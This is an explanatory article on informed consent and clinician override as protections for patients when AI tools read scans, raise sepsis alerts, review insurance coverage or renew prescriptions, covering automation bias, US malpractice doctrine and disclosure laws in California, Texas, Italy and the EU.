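# Informed consent and clinician override as protections for patients when AI shapes health-care decisions

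## Where AI enters decisions about patients, and what consent and override are meant to do

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will get worse, judge whether an insurance plan should pay for a treatment and, in a few places, issue prescriptions. Most of these systems are statistical models. Developers train them on past cases to produce a score, a label or text for a new patient. Some models are "black boxes", which can mean that not even the programmers know exactly which factors produced a given output (Cohen, 2020, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*).

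Any AI system used in patient care will sometimes be wrong. People usually cite two protections for the patient when that happens. The patient gives informed consent and may refuse, and a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients) can overrule the system. Both ideas are older than the software. Consent became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, and having a person check a machine's output comes from engineering. How well either one works depends a good deal on where in a patient's care the software is used.

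### Four settings

In the most familiar arrangement, called decision support, software gives a clinician a prediction, finding or recommendation, and the clinician makes the decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. Nothing happens to the patient until the endocrinologist decides whether to order a biopsy.

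Other software runs in the background of a hospital's electronic records without a clinician having to consult it. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software computes each inpatient's risk from data such as pulse, temperature and blood tests, and warns staff when the risk crosses a threshold. Cohen mentions similar tools that predict cardiac arrest or the need for a transfer to intensive care. Patients often know nothing about these tools. The Council of Europe, in its analysis of AI and the doctor-patient relationship, observes that hospitals often class risk-prediction tools as "operational", like other administrative systems, and so do not treat them as part of clinical decisions. Some institutions, however, ask patients for explicit consent to a system that identifies people at risk of dying within 48 hours.

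Insurers review coverage away from the bedside. Under prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to spend three weeks in a rehabilitation centre after a hip fracture, but the insurer's software predicts that such patients can go home after two. The insurer may then decline to pay for the third week. The patient is still allowed to stay, but one who cannot afford the extra week will not get it. Coverage can also influence what the doctor chooses. Cohen imagines a payer that lets physicians ignore an AI recommendation but covers only the option the AI recommended.

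In an autonomous system, the output takes effect without a clinician approving each case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of one such system, IDx-DR, which primary-care offices use to check images of the eye for damage from diabetes. It recommends either referral to a specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician interprets the image. A newer system, a chatbot in Utah called Doctronic, asks patients about their medical history, checks a national pharmacy database and can send a prescription renewal to a local pharmacy. But doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, when ABC News published *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

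### What informed consent is, and what it protects

Informed consent is a competent patient's voluntary authorisation of care, given after someone has disclosed the relevant facts and the patient has understood them. The definition has five elements:

- Disclosure: the clinician tells the patient the relevant facts.
- Understanding: the patient takes them in.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the choice.
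- Competence: the patient is able to understand and decide.
- Authorisation: the patient gives permission, knowing that it is permission.

"Relevant facts" needs a limit, since no patient could absorb everything a doctor knows. The usual limit is material information, meaning the facts a reasonable patient would find significant when accepting or refusing care. Critics of consent rules had complained that some procedures carry too many risks to explain, so Beauchamp and Faden (1995) emphasize in *Informed Consent* that only the material risks need explaining.

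Authorisation is the element of informed consent most easily lost in practice. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent said that it had something to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and in answer to a related question only 9 percent said that it involved the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought it meant giving the patient information. The survey is old, but the term still has the two meanings that caused the confusion. In the first, a patient who has substantial understanding and is substantially free of control by others intentionally authorises a professional to do something. In the second, a patient gives whatever approval the institution's rules count as valid, typically a signature. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may give consent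 in the first sense that is not legally valid, and an adult who signs a form without reading it may consent only in the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out seven rationales for requiring consent. The simplest is protection. Although doctors know more medicine, patients care more about their own good than any doctor does, and the power to refuse protects them from neglectful or overconfident clinicians. Since the 1970s the leading rationale has been autonomy, which holds that people should govern their own lives by their own plans. These two rationales can conflict. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may die as a result, and doctors must still respect the refusal, so protecting health cannot be the only reason to require consent. Other rationales are that consent guards against assault, deceit and coercion, supports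 public trust in medicine, or keeps patients out of the arbitrary control of people they depend on. Philosophers have raised objections to all seven, and the encyclopedia does not choose among them.

Consent gives a non-expert a veto over what others do to her, but it was never a procedure for finding out whether the expert is right. The requirement is also strongest for interventions in the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a testicular examination without consent, which is a serious wrong, with a doctor studying a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk, which may not breach consent requirements. A program that computes a risk score from records the hospital already holds seems closer to looking at the mole, even when the score changes the patient's treatment. Cohen notes that the law in some American states similarly requires informed consent only for surgery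 and other invasive procedures.

### Human in the loop, override and automation bias

Having a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. When that person is a clinician, medical writers often say "clinician in the loop". According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. The purpose of the arrangement is to allow clinician override, in which the clinician rejects or changes the AI system's recommendation before it affects the patient.

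Even when physicians can formally overrule an AI recommendation, how hard it is to do so depends on how the hospital has set up the choice. Cohen puts the word "overrule" in scare quotes for this reason. The recommendation may be mere information, which the physician can freely ignore. It may also be a default, so that a physician who wants to depart from it has to record the departure, consult a colleague or even go before a committee of experts.

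Even without a formal default, overriding the AI burdens the clinician more than accepting its advice. If the endocrinologist in the thyroid example accepts the AI's flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they must write a justification and reassure a patient who now knows that a computer suspects cancer. If the software is correct, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the whole model depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients while also reliably detecting and correcting the errors of complex software.

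The best-known reason to doubt that assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no advice.

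*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that compared participants who had computerised alerts with participants who had none. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, but incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6 percent. Some participants acted on false alarms (commission). Others missed dangerous prescriptions that the software had not flagged (omission). They overlooked 28.7 percent more errors than people working without alerts, and some of the missed errors were potentially lethal. Omissions were somewhat more common than commissions, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions tested, so the experiment does not establish which is more common.

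Errors of omission are harder to override. A clinician can reject a false sepsis alert, but when the software misses a case, no alert appears. The clinician then has to notice unaided that the patient is deteriorating, on a ward where staff have learned to expect a warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

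### Which protection exists in which setting

Before asking how well consent and override work, it is worth checking whether the patient has them at all.

| Setting | Can the patient consent or refuse? | Can a clinician override the output before it affects the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a clinician (scan reader) | Yes, to the biopsy or treatment; to the use of the software only if someone mentions it | Yes |
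| Monitoring in hospital records (sepsis alert) | Yes, to treatment that follows an alert; seldom to the monitoring | Yes, if an alert appears; a missed case leaves nothing to override |
| Insurer's coverage review | Yes, to the treatment; refusing the review usually means forgoing the coverage | The treating clinician cannot; a reviewer working for the insurer may be able to |
| Autonomous system (prescription renewal) | Yes, if the patient knows that it is software and can see a doctor instead | No, once clinicians stop approving each case |

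Patients have the least protection in the insurance row. The patient never meaningfully agreed to the algorithm, and the doctor who knows the patient has no authority over the result, so the decision can only be challenged afterwards. The autonomous row offers more protection than it may appear to, because a patient who asks for a service can at least learn what is providing it. Utah requires that participants in its prescription renewal programme be told they are interacting with AI, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

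### Two chains

A "yes" in the table means only that the protection can start. Each protection requires a series of steps, and it fails if any step fails.

Consent works only if someone tells the patient, the patient understands, an alternative exists and the patient can use it. Cohen opens with a man who has prostate cancer and whose physician recommends surgery over active surveillance. She explains the operation and its risks at length but never mentions that she used an AI system to reach the recommendation, so the first condition is not met for the AI's role. Had she told him, he might not have understood. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, by Dougherty, points to research showing that patients regularly fail to understand basic facts that professionals disclose to them, and a statistical model is harder to explain than most operations. If he did understand and objected,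 he would need an alternative, such as a second physician who works without the software and is near enough, affordable enough and available soon enough to be of use. An unconscious patient cannot be told at all, so in emergencies doctors fall back on presumed consent, a judgment that the patient would have agreed if able to.

Override works only if the clinician notices the error, trusts their own judgment over the machine's, has the authority to act, and acts in time. The endocrinologist has noticed a conflict but may still defer to software that has been right on the last fifty scans. A junior doctor may be sure that the output is wrong but need a senior colleague's approval to depart from it. A nurse may have both the confidence and the authority but reach the patient too late.

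An override that depends on four steps can fail often even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If a tool gives wrong advice on 50 patients out of 1,000, clinicians would stop about 20 of those errors and about 30 would get through. For the whole chain to succeed 80 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed nearly 95 percent of the time.

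The 41 percent figure relies on a strong assumption, that the steps fail independently, and it changes a lot without it. If the same 20 percent of cases defeat every step, all the steps work in the other 80 percent. If each step fails in a different 20 percent of cases, they all work in only 20 percent. Real failures probably cluster. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a machine's error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. A clinician in that position also has little time to act on any doubt. This clustering would raise the average above 41 percent, but it would concentrate the uncaught errors among patients whose clinicians are most stretched.

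## What patients must be told about AI in their care

The prostate patient in Cohen's example agreed to surgery without knowing that software had recommended it. In most American states, his doctor probably broke no law by not telling him. Legislators in California, Texas, Italy and the European Union have since passed disclosure rules that cover AI, though only some of those rules would have helped him.

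*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates several issues that "consent for medical AI" can refer to: whether the patient validly consented to the operation, whether the AI's part in the recommendation was material to his decision, and whether the hospital processed his health data lawfully. A hospital can have a signed form and a lawful basis for using the data while the patient knows nothing about the AI. What his doctor had to tell him about it depends on whether its part in the recommendation was material to his decision.

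### How courts decide what a doctor must disclose

American states split roughly evenly between two standards for what doctors must tell patients. Under the physician-based standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court stated in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would customarily disclose in similar circumstances. Under the patient-based standard, the doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find material. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyze him. Cohen notes that most courts apply this test to a fairly short list, which includes the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the option of doing nothing, and the risks and benefits of each, but not how the doctor arrived at the recommendation.

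A patient who sues must show that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that the risk then occurred, and that the patient (or a prudent person in the same position) would have refused treatment if told about it. An emergency can excuse the doctor's failure to disclose.

These requirements are already difficult for the prostate patient to meet. Suppose the surgery leaves him incontinent. His doctor warned him about incontinence, so he accepted that risk. He would have to argue that the undisclosed risk was that the software might recommend the wrong treatment, and then persuade a court that he would have chosen active surveillance if he had known about it.

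### When silence about the AI might breach the duty

The physician-based standard gives little guidance on a new technology, because doctors have not yet formed a custom about disclosing it. Cohen has the impression that few physicians mention the older computer aids they use in the background, which counts against a duty to disclose AI. He otherwise reasons by analogy, as a common-law judge would.

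The analogy least favourable to the patient treats the AI as one more input to the doctor's thinking. A doctor deciding on surgery may draw on a lecture she partly remembers, a recent journal article and the outcomes of her last thirty patients. The law does not require her to disclose these sources, and most patients would find it odd if she did. By this analogy, she would not have to disclose her use of AI either.

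Cohen distinguishes relying on an AI system that nobody can explain from consulting a Magic 8-Ball, which a reasonable patient would certainly want to know about. A doctor has no reason to think the 8-Ball works, but she may have good reason to think the software does. Doctors already recommend aspirin without telling patients that they do not know how it works, and they prescribe most drugs because the FDA approved them, without having studied the trials. These examples suggest a rule that doctors must disclose their reliance on an AI system unless regulatory approval or comparable evidence supports it. Cohen finds the rule interesting but doubts that it matches what patients care about. He also asks why a government that wants such systems vetted would not require the vetting directly.

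Some cases about substitute surgeons are more promising for the patient. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man who said he had asked for one urologist found out that two others from the same practice had operated on him, and the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed his claims to go forward. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest court held that a doctor needs the patient's consent before using a non-doctor for significant portions of an operation. If software in effect chose the treatment, perhaps the patient likewise consented to one decision-maker and got another. This argument is strongest where the doctor adopts the software's output automatically, and weaker where she weighs it with other information. The analogy is also imperfect because both cases concerned who performed the surgery, not who recommended it.

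Disclosure of financial interests provides another analogy. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without mentioning that he intended to develop a cell line from it, and the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. The analogy fits AI systems that a hospital buys to cut costs much better than those it buys to improve care.

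Cohen concludes that doctors will generally not be liable for failing to mention the AI. He considers a claim more plausible when the system is especially opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, when the hospital uses it to save money, or when the case involves surgery. A claim is most plausible when a patient asks about AI and gets a false answer, but few patients know to ask. Little had changed by October 2025, when the law professor Sara Gerke said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that case law was limited and that current doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose in most cases.

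On the substitute-surgeon analogy, a doctor is in a stronger position if she overruled the software than if she followed it, because she has plainly made the decision herself. The materiality test could support the opposite conclusion. If the software had favoured surveillance, the patient might well have wanted to know, much as he would want to know that a second doctor disagreed, and he would find it easier to prove that knowing would have changed his mind. However, his doctor must describe surveillance as an alternative anyway, and if the software is just another input, she need not explain how she came to reject its advice. Under current law she probably has no duty to mention the AI in either case, but a patient who isn't told about it loses more if she overruled its advice.

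### Whether patients find it material

In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) also start by comparing AI tools with ordinary inputs to care. Clinicians already use automatic readers of heart tracings, rule-based risk scores and summaries from UpToDate, a reference service for doctors. These affect treatment, but clinicians do not usually discuss them with patients. Mello, Char and Xu ask whether clinicians should treat AI tools the same way.

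Mello and colleagues cite recent surveys in which 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about its use in their care. Between 70 and 80 percent had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

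According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues caution that disclosing every AI tool is impractical and not always in patients' interests, because it could overwhelm them and erode trust. They offer a framework for deciding which tools to disclose. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that the framework focuses on tools that a human oversees because autonomous AI is still rare in health care.

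The surveys are weaker evidence of materiality than they look, because a person can be uncomfortable with AI and still have the operation. In 2020, Cohen described a better test, in which researchers would give people a medical scenario with or without the information about AI and see whether it changes what they choose. Even this test would show only what actual patients care about, and not what a "reasonable" patient should care about, which is partly a moral judgment.

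Basing disclosure rules on how much patients care about AI is also partly circular, because how much they care depends on how common they think it is, which depends partly on whether doctors have to mention it. Singling AI out can also make patients wary of it. Cohen compares this with special consent requirements for abortion, which legislators often intend as a deterrent.

Patients differ in how much they want to be told about AI in their care. In survey results covered by Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI* (2024), women wanted notice more than men did, and white respondents wanted it more than Black respondents did. The researchers still thought the public's preference was clear enough for health systems to move on to when and how to notify people. They added that notice may be necessary but not sufficient.

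### Where patients' advocates and doctors disagree

*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports focus groups in which participants' views on disclosure varied with their jobs. Patient advocates and ethicists tended to agree that clinicians should notify patients at the point of care, especially when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan or writes to them through an online portal. Physicians worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should need permission for the type of suture they use, and what they should do if a patient demanded one the surgeon thought was wrong. The same participant feared that doctors on call at night might avoid looking something up if they would then have to disclose it.

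The suture comparison is the physicians' best argument, but *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a qualitative study of patients, directly answers this kind of argument. It lists several ways AI tools differ from a colleague's advice or a standard clinical tool. Clinicians often cannot explain an AI tool's output, and the evidence that it benefits patients is inconsistent. The tool typically prompts an action, whereas a reference work only provides information. Its output also almost always arrives without the clinician asking for it. Not all of these differences are clear-cut, since an automatic ECG reader also gives an interpretation without being asked. But the inconsistent evidence of benefit seems important, and it is close to the condition under which Cohen thought disclosure might make sense.

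The study also argues that patients' stated wish to know outweighs hypothetical worries about disclosure. For the reasons given above, that wish is not enough to establish a legal duty to disclose, though it gives more support to an ethical one. Some writers reject any such duty. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that mandatory disclosure may harm patients by helping others avoid accountability.

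Much of this dispute is about telling patients, which is less demanding than asking their permission. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* claims that there is no precedent for asking permission before using a technology for diagnosis or treatment, but also urges doctors to inform patients about AI openly and in good time. These positions are compatible because a doctor can tell a patient about the software without offering to work without it.

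The United States has some precedent. Cohen found a 2012 Utah appeals case, *Nguyen v. IHC*, about a severely injured child who needed constant ventilation. To move him to another floor for a scan, the hospital let his doctor use a portable ventilator brought in for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed on the way, and the child died shortly afterwards. The court held that a hospital which authorises unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. Few courts seem to have built on the decision, but it would fit a hospital that uses an AI system it has barely tested.

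Several proposals match the level of disclosure to the risk. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* recommends simple disclosure for low-risk systems and a full process of informed consent or refusal for high-risk ones. For systems in between, it recommends assent, which requires more of the clinician than disclosure but less than formal consent. Rose, a co-author of another framework, told Relias Media that riskier AI calls for more patient involvement, but that a lengthy consent process can confuse patients and interfere with good care. Under any such scheme, the prostate patient's doctor would presumably have to tell him about the software, since it affected an irreversible operation.

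### Four disclosure laws

Legislatures can act before courts decide what is material. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), held in the AGORA archive of AI laws, covers messages to patients. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect in September 2025, covers diagnosis. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of it. Italy's Law 132/2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), includes an article on health care.

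| Law | What triggers the duty | If a clinician has reviewed the output | What the patient may do once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health | No notice needed | Contact a human, following instructions in the message |
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | Notice still needed; review is compulsory | Nothing specified |
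| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless that is obvious | No notice needed if a human properly reviewed and sent the output | Nothing specified |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | AI technologies are in use in the person's health care | No exemption | Nothing specified |

California's law would not have helped the prostate patient, because he received no AI-generated message. The software advised his doctor, who then spoke to him herself. If she had used generative AI to draft a letter to him and then read it through, the letter would have been exempt, because the law exempts any communication that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The statute sets no standard for how careful the review must be. A patient who gets a reviewed message loses the disclaimer and depends entirely on the reviewer to catch any mistake. If no one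 has reviewed the message, a letter or email must carry the disclaimer prominently at the beginning, a chat must display it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. The law does not cover messages about appointments and billing.

Texas takes nearly the opposite approach. A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell patients and must review the records the AI creates according to the state medical board's standards. The prostate patient's doctor would have had to disclose the software, apparently even if she did not follow it, because the duty depends on use. But the statute does not specify when or how she must tell him. It requires disclosure "to the practitioner's patients", which might allow a general notice that he signs with the other paperwork. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for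 a knowing one. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a second Texas statute, HB 149, requires written notice in plain language when a patient interacts with an AI system. The patient must receive it by the date of treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI. A hospital that builds its own chatbot counts as a provider too. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists health-care chatbots among the systems covered and warns that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty. But it excludes "backend decision-support systems", in which the user sees an output but cannot interact with the system.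 Even if the prostate patient's doctor could question her software directly, the notice would go to her, not the patient, because she would be the one interacting with it. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26(11) will require organisations that use certain of those systems to inform people when AI makes or assists decisions about them, which could fill part of the gap. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

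Italy's law has the broadest wording. Article 7 gives the person concerned a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies, and it leaves every decision on prevention, diagnosis and treatment to the medical profession. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* interprets this right as a legal duty to disclose whenever AI is used in a patient's care. Under that interpretation, the prostate patient would have had to be told. But under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so a hospital could argue that the right in Article 7 adds little. Article 7 also does not specify who must inform the patient, or when.

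### What the patient can do with the information

Of the four disclosure provisions, only California's adds a practical step to the notice, a way for patients to reach a person. None of the four gives patients a right to the same care without AI.

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns clinicians who use language models, argues that autonomy gives patients no unrestricted right to decide which aids clinicians use in their thinking. Some reasons for refusing are stronger than others. Patients may object that the hospital would send their records to an outside company, or that nobody has validated the model on people like them. To raise such objections, they need to know what the system does, how far a human checks it and where their data go. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* likewise calls for telling patients what the AI is doing in their care, not only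 that "AI is used". A one-line disclaimer with clear instructions for contacting a human would satisfy California's statute without telling patients any of this.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that clinicians respect a patient's refusal of AI when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and that patients who refuse not receive delayed or inferior care because of it. The prostate patient could probably find an alternative, because a urologist can weigh surgery against surveillance without the software. A patient whose hospital runs every scan through the same program may not be able to find one.

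## Why a patient's consent does not make an AI system safe

If the prostate patient's doctor had told him about the software and he had agreed to its use, the software would still have been wrong just as often. His agreement matters to whether she treated him with respect, but being asked could make him safer only if it led him to turn down a bad tool. To make that choice, he would need to understand her explanation and have another way to get the same care, and she would need to know how well the software works on patients like him. Often at least one of these conditions isn't met.

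### Forms and explanations

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, describe consent forms that now include billing permissions, security expectations and disclosures required by state law, all before the patient considers any particular treatment. These forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. A hospital that adds a sentence about AI to such a form may comply with a disclosure statute while informing almost no patients. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* likewise describes traditional consent forms as often static, text-heavy and technically dense.

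Better explanations help patients understand risks. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial with patients facing coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who put their questions to GPT-3.0, an early language model, understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual consent conversation with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. But doctors have known the risks of angiography for decades. An AI system's risks are harder to explain because someone has to measure them first.

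There is less evidence on how well patients understand information about AI itself. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients mock labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The patients rated their own comprehension as good, but people can think they understand a label when they don't.

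Patients also seem to like short notices. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants preferred the shortest wording on offer, "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools," which does not contain the word AI. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a compromise that would take 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician gives a one-sentence disclosure and a 30-second summary of the tool's purpose and weaknesses, and offers a link to more detail. The clinician then asks the patient to say in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, which would at least reveal if the patient had not understood.

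### Risks that nobody can describe

Doctors can tell patients only what they know, and often nobody has established how accurate an AI tool is for people like the patient, which is the fact that matters most to that patient. Hatherley lists some of the reasons. Systems often perform worse in a new hospital than they did in testing, they tend to be overconfident, and their accuracy can decline over time. Many also perform significantly better on white patients than on others. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a small UK pilot survey in which one of the 42 respondents, a dermatologist, wrote that much of the AI in the field is "not fit for skin of colour". This is one doctor's opinion rather than a measurement, but a patient with dark skin would want to know about it.

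A tool's overall accuracy can hide poor performance for a minority group. A developer might test a tool on 1,000 people, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority. If the tool is right for 96 percent of the majority (912 people) and 70 percent of the minority (35 people), it is right for 947 people overall. A doctor could then truthfully tell a minority patient that the tool is about 95 percent accurate, even though the best estimate for that patient is 70 percent. That estimate is itself uncertain, because with only 50 people in the group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. If the developer never broke down the results by group, the doctor would have no way of knowing to warn the patient.

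Patients may not react to a warning that an AI model's training data are unrepresentative. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI model diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The researchers randomly varied what they told people about each visit. Telling people that the training data were representative of the US population made them about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a visit than telling them nothing about the data. Telling them that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing. People may have assumed the worst when told nothing, or they may not have seen how the training data could affect the diagnosis.

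### Tools that nobody can decline

Spector-Bagdady and London use the term "front-door consent" for forms that patients must accept to receive any care at a clinic. Such a form is a contract of adhesion, in which one side writes the terms and the other can only accept or refuse them. They regard this consent as coerced and often unwitting. Someone with chest pain will sign a form that a healthy person choosing a family doctor might reject over a clause about AI.

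Other tools do not offer even that choice. Patients and clinicians typically cannot opt out of a sepsis alert, for example. Hatherley adds that where machine learning is part of X-ray machines, MRI scanners or heart monitors, it may be too much to expect hospitals to offer an alternative without it. In some places an AI system may be the only diagnostic tool available. Explaining such tools more clearly would not give patients a choice about their use.

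### What consent can justify

Spector-Bagdady and London argue that these failures matter morally, for a reason that would still apply if hospitals fixed the forms.

1. Consent changes what others may do to a person. It makes permissible some acts that would otherwise be illegal or unethical, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient.
2. It is suited to choices that depend on the patient's own values. The more private a choice is, and the less it directly affects other people, the stronger the person's right to make it.
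3. Many decisions in medicine are of another kind. How a hospital buys equipment or keeps its operating rooms sterile affects all its patients, and the hospital has to justify those practices by the good they do (beneficence) and by their fairness (justice).
4. Whether an AI system is safe, effective and equitable enough to use belongs with the sterile operating room.
5. A patient's consent therefore cannot make up for a lack of evidence that the system is good enough.

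A patient can reasonably choose whether to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but cannot choose whether a sepsis alert runs. A hospital needs adequate evidence for both systems before it uses either, and before it makes sense to ask which of them calls for consent.

Spector-Bagdady and London partly disagree with Cohen, who thought a legal duty to disclose AI was most plausible where the doctor has no good reason to believe its recommendation. They agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this, but argue that a doctor with credible reason to think a tool faulty should not ask for consent to use it.

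Patients regularly consent to unproven treatments in clinical trials, but a trial normally needs approval from an ethics committee, which weighs the risks before anyone approaches a patient. Spector-Bagdady and London want this order, with consent as a second check after the committee's review. A hospital that used an untested AI tool in ordinary care and relied on patients' consent would skip that review.

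The fourth premise needs qualifying, because a system can be safe by any ordinary standard and still have someone's values built into it. Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to improve its quality. Developers also choose how readily a tool should flag a scan as suspicious. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms, and patients differ over which error they fear more. Consent matters for such choices. If the prostate patient's software ranked survival above continence, he and his doctor could allow for that, provided the doctor knew. So the argument holds for a minimum standard of evidence, below which no patient's agreement should count, and leaves room for patients' values above it.

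### Whether a duty to disclose could do harm

Hatherley thinks clinicians have no ethical duty to disclose their use of AI. His claim covers only decision support, and he leaves open that disclosure might still be better than silence. He challenges four arguments for such a duty.

The first argument is that AI systems carry risks that patients are entitled to hear about. Hatherley considers some of these risks exaggerated. The main danger from doctored input data, for example, is insurance fraud, and software can usually detect it. He takes poor performance in new settings seriously, but thinks a hospital should respond by restricting the tool or no longer using it. He also sees a double standard in making doctors disclose a program's biases when nobody expects them to disclose their own.

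The second argument rests on a right to refuse AI. The third is that AI use is material to patients because it would change their decisions. Hatherley answers that patients' reactions cannot determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. The fourth argument concerns autonomy. A doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot explain her advice, and disclosing her use of AI does not help, since she could add only that the advice came from the system.

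Hatherley thinks most of these worries are really about tools that are badly designed, introduced too early or used for the wrong purpose. A duty to disclose could make matters worse, because hospitals and developers could use it as a "buffer" against accountability. A doctor who mentioned the AI every time could claim to have done her due diligence, however poor the tool was. This is a prediction, and Hatherley does not document a case, but the incentive is easy to see because a notice costs far less than testing a system on the hospital's own patients.

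Patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* differed on whether they needed to be told that their doctor had used AI. One man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told, because he would then know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

The natural reply to Hatherley is that a patient who knows about the AI can ask how accurate it is, seek a second opinion or report a mistake. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus-group study, participants did want to know how accurate the tools were and whether AI had found the abnormality on a scan. One wanted to hear about the AI before seeing the doctor, to have time to think about it.

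How much informed consent protects patients depends on the error. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) quotes a physician whose note-taking software had recorded a diagnosis that the physician did not think the patient had. A patient who knows that software drafted the note has a reason to read it and can spot a disease nobody mentioned. But when a sepsis alert fails to sound, the patient sees no sign of the error. A patient whose scan is misread cannot see the error herself either, but she can ask another doctor to look at the scan.

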